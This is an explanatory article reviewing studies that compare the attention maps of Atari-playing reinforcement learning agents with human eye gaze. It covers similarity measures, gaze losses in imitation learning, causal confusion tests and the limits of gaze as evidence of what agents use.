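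The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, and holding the key down ran it at a third of its normal speed. At full speed, a person's reaction can come 17 frames after the event that prompted it, so the recording would pair the action with the wrong frame. Pausing also gives players time to look at everything relevant. In Frostbite, a player spent 217 milliseconds and a single look on one simple frame, but 1,158 milliseconds and several eye movements on a complicated one. Players' scores matched or beat known world records in eight games, so the recordings show careful, unhurried play.

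Researchers turn gaze points into a map by blurring each point into a spot with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle. On an 84 by 84 frame, that is about two pixels horizontally and three vertically.

### Two measures of similarity

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used two measures to compare agents with these players. Let P be the agent's map and Q the human one, each scaled to sum to 1. The correlation coefficient is

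CC(P, Q) = σ(P, Q) / (σ_P σ_Q)

where σ(P, Q) is the covariance of the two maps, and σ_P and σ_Q are their standard deviations. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the maps have no linear relation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is lower for better matches:

KL(P, Q) = Σᵢ Qᵢ log(ε + Qᵢ / (ε + Pᵢ))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose people divide their gaze equally between the ball and the paddle and ignore the bricks and the score. One agent's attention map puts a third of its weight each on the ball, the paddle and the bricks, and another agent's map puts all its weight on the ball. Both maps have a correlation of 0.58 with human gaze, but the KL divergence is 0.41 for the map that includes the bricks and about 17 for the map that leaves out the paddle.

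Guo and colleagues wanted a measure that treats these errors differently, because people can attend to things they aren't looking at. KL divergence still penalizes extra attention indirectly. Weight on the bricks leaves less for the ball and paddle, which is why the first agent's divergence isn't zero.

### 540 agents in six games

Guo and colleagues trained 540 agents with PPO on Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pacman and Seaquest, varying only the random seed and the discount factor within each game. The agents had no attention modules, and their saliency maps came from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method, so the results may not hold for attention weights. When Nikulin and colleagues compared maps from attention modules with human gaze, some of the maps matched it little better than chance.

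For each game, the researchers took 100 frames from a trained agent's play. Nobody had recorded human gaze on those frames, so they used a network trained on the Atari-HEAD gaze recordings to predict it. On recordings held out for testing, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze. That is accurate by the standards of the field, but the human gaze in the comparison is still an estimate.

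The average correlation between the agents' maps and predicted gaze was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after it. This is still a loose match, since a correlation of 0.320 means that one map accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. Similarity to gaze also rose with the agents' scores. Over ten points in training, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.813 in five games. (It is undefined in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents never scored.)

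Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, even if neither affects the other. As a partial check, Guo and colleagues also compared the agents' maps with a map of motion and a map of eye-catching colours, brightness and edges. Similarity to these maps correlated less with the score than similarity to gaze did, averaging 0.404 for motion and −0.258 for the eye-catching features. In some games, however, the correlation for motion was nearly as high as for gaze (0.641 against 0.664 in Breakout, and 0.819 against 0.910 in Ms. Pacman). In these games, the agents may simply have learned to follow moving objects, which people also watch.

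Comparing finished agents avoids this problem, because it doesn't follow the same agents through training. Across 24 models per game, trained with other algorithms such as DQN and Rainbow, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.631, ranging from 0.298 in Frostbite to 0.927 in Ms. Pacman. Frostbite was also the exception when the researchers repeated the training analysis with real eye fixations. In that game, the agents' maps tended to cover fewer fixated points as scores rose, although the trend was not statistically significant.

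### How far ahead the agent looks

Averaged over the games, the agents' attention maps were most like human gaze when the discount factor γ was 0.9, below its default of 0.99. At 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for 0.35 of an immediate point, compared with 0.90 at the default. In Breakout, agents trained with 0.9 attended mainly to the ball, while those trained with 0.9999 attended to the number of lives left. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raised the score by 15% in Seaquest and 18% in Ms. Pacman, though the default gave the best score in most games.

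A player can glance at the oxygen bar in Seaquest, remember the level and look elsewhere, so most frames will show no gaze there. An agent that constantly reads the bar would look less human even if both were using the same information. Comparing agents' attention with human gaze therefore doesn't show that people plan only a few steps ahead.

### Failures and unfamiliar frames

Guo and colleagues also used gaze to ask whether agents fail because they overlook something or because they choose badly. They took 100 frames from just before an agent lost a life in each game except Freeway, which the agents played almost perfectly. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent's maps resembled human gaze less than they did in ordinary frames, which the researchers interpret as a failure of perception. In Ms. Pacman and Seaquest, the maps resembled gaze more, which suggests a poor choice of action. In one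 Ms. Pacman frame, the agent and human maps both highlight the ghost that is about to catch the character.

The timing of these frames makes that interpretation doubtful. Just before a death, the threat is usually right next to the character, where both a person and an agent would probably attend. The agent may have overlooked the ghost a second earlier, when the agent could still have escaped. In a Seaquest example, both maps highlight an oxygen bar that is already empty. Comparing maps over the few seconds before each death would be a better test.

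The researchers then compared agents' attention with human gaze on late frames from human games, where scores were higher than any agent had reached. The two became less similar in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where new objects appear, such as a polar bear. They became more similar in Ms. Pacman and Seaquest, where familiar objects become faster and more numerous. The decrease fits the idea that agents have trouble recognising new objects, but Guo and colleagues say controlled experiments are needed to explain the increase.

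### Teaching agents with gaze

Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, trained agents to look where people look. They added a gaze loss to three forms of imitation learning, in which agents learn from recorded human play. This makes the attention supervised. Their method reduces the last convolutional layer to one number per location, applies a softmax to get a map f, and compares it with the gaze map g:

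L = (1 − α) · L_imitation + α Σᵢ gᵢ log((gᵢ + ε) / (fᵢ + ε))

where α sets the strength of the gaze loss. Saran and colleagues intend this to penalise only missed regions. But the softmax makes f sum to 1, so activity elsewhere still raises the loss indirectly.

| Method | What the agent learns from human play | Amount of play | Average gain | Games improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | To copy the player's actions | 15 minutes | 95% | 19 of 20 |
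| Cloning from observation | To copy actions inferred from the frames | 300 minutes | 343% | 12 of 20 |
| T-REX | A reward function, from games ranked by score | 30 minutes | 390% | 15 of 20 |

A few games strongly affect these averages. Centipede accounts for much of the 343%, and the 390% has a standard error of 204 percentage points. The improvement in 19 of 20 games is stronger evidence that gaze helps. Using a map of motion instead of gaze also helped cloning from observation, but less on average.

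The researchers learned more about what the agents use by testing for causal confusion, in which an agent learns to rely on something that accompanies the right action without being a reason for it. They printed the previous action on each frame. Because successive actions are often the same, an agent can predict many of them from the text and ignore the game. The text reduced the average score of cloned agents by 47.8% without the gaze loss and by 34.0% with it. The gaze loss apparently made the agents rely less on the text but did not eliminate the problem.

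Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) found much smaller benefits when they retested Saran and colleagues' loss in *GABRIL*. They recorded new players in 15 Atari games because cloning had worked poorly with the Atari-HEAD data. The loss improved cloning by an average of only 1.4%, or 0.8% when the previous action was printed on the screen. GABRIL, which uses a different loss and includes gaze from neighbouring frames, improved it by 13.0% without the printed action and 27.1% with it. According to the published scores, printing the action lowered agents' scores by an average of about 30% with ordinary cloning and with Saran and colleagues' loss, and by about 22% with GABRIL. Gaze can therefore reduce causal confusion, but the benefit depends on how it is used in training.

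Gaze may also be useful only some of the time. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (Thammineni, Manjunatha and Esfahani, 2020) added a gate that controls whether the action network receives a predicted gaze map on each frame. The gate let the map through on 7% of frames in Seaquest and on no more than 37% in any of the six games. In Breakout, it opened as the ball approached the paddle and closed after the paddle hit it.

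In Ms. Pacman, the gated agent averaged 1,258 points. AGIL, an earlier method that uses gaze on every frame, averaged 1,008. A version with a random gate averaged 542, and ordinary cloning averaged 265. The gated agent also beat AGIL in four other games and tied with it in Breakout. The random gate is a useful control, but it opened on about half of the frames, so it differed from the agent's own gate in how often it used gaze as well as when. The baseline was also weak, which makes large percentage gains easier to achieve. Ordinary cloning scored 1,959 in Ms. Pacman in Banayeeanzade and colleagues' experiments, which used different recordings and settings.

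*GazeAct* applies the gaze loss directly to a robot policy's attention weights, and average success over 18 tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. On six tasks where the researchers varied the strength of the loss, success was 59.5% without it, 73.5% with a weak version and 38.0% with a strong one, so pushing attention harder towards human gaze can evidently make a policy worse.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues call their agents highly interpretable because the network's activity covers bicycles and oncoming cars in a driving simulator. But the loss trained the network to produce that pattern, so the pattern is weak evidence that the driving depends on it. The test with the printed action is better evidence because it measures behaviour.

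### From human-like to understandable

People can attend to something without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. An experiment by Krauss and Yairi suggests that gaze misses much of what a player needs. They trained agents that saw only the 16% of the frame where a model predicted people had looked most in the last three seconds. These agents scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is an agent that sees the full frame. Agents using the equally sparse masks that predict players' actions scored 1.10.

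In Enduro, for example, players mostly look at the road ahead, but the action masks also include the player's own car. Players may keep track of their car in peripheral vision, or the car may just help a network predict their actions. No recording of covert attention exists to settle this. An agent that attends to its own car could therefore be more like a person than the comparison with gaze suggests.

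Similarity to gaze can also come from the layout of the screen. Krauss and Yairi measured how well masks matched gaze, on a scale where 1 is chance. Masks based on human play scored 3.75, masks based on agents' play scored 3.25, and a plain spot in the centre of the screen scored 2.92. In Enduro, the spot scored higher than the human-play masks, at 5.05 compared with 3.36. Guo and colleagues' motion and colour maps don't control for screen layout.

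A map summed over many frames can hide differences between how an agent and a person look around. In *CR-Eyes*, Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that sees only part of the screen at a time and chooses where to look next. Early in the game, its overall map resembled the human players', but the sequence of places it looked at did not. In one scene it kept looking at an empty area while its character was in another corner. It averaged 20 points in Seaquest, compared with 156 for non-expert people, so an agent can play poorly and still have a fairly human-like map.

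Changing an agent's goal can help show why its attention resembles human gaze. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) studies a model trained without gaze data, which learns eye movements by reinforcement learning to describe scenes. The paper compares the model's fixations with those of 50 people viewing 147 images, and uses versions trained for other goals, such as finding the smallest object, as controls. With Atari agents, researchers could change which objects earn points and see whether the similarity to human gaze falls.

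An agent can also play well using cues that people ignore. The Pong agents that failed when their opponent became invisible had relied on its paddle to locate the ball. An accurate attention map of such an agent may look wrong to a person, and training the agent to produce a more human-like map could hide its reliance on those cues without removing it. Even when an agent and a person attend to the same object, they may use it differently, as when the Ms. Pacman agent attended to a ghost and ran into it.

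Guo and colleagues suggest using differences between an agent's attention and human gaze to decide what to test. In Breakout, for example, researchers could change the displayed number of lives while an agent that seems to attend to it is playing. If its play changes, the agent uses something that people rarely look at. If its play stays the same across many games, the highlight may have come from the blurring, or the agent may use the number only for its value estimate.
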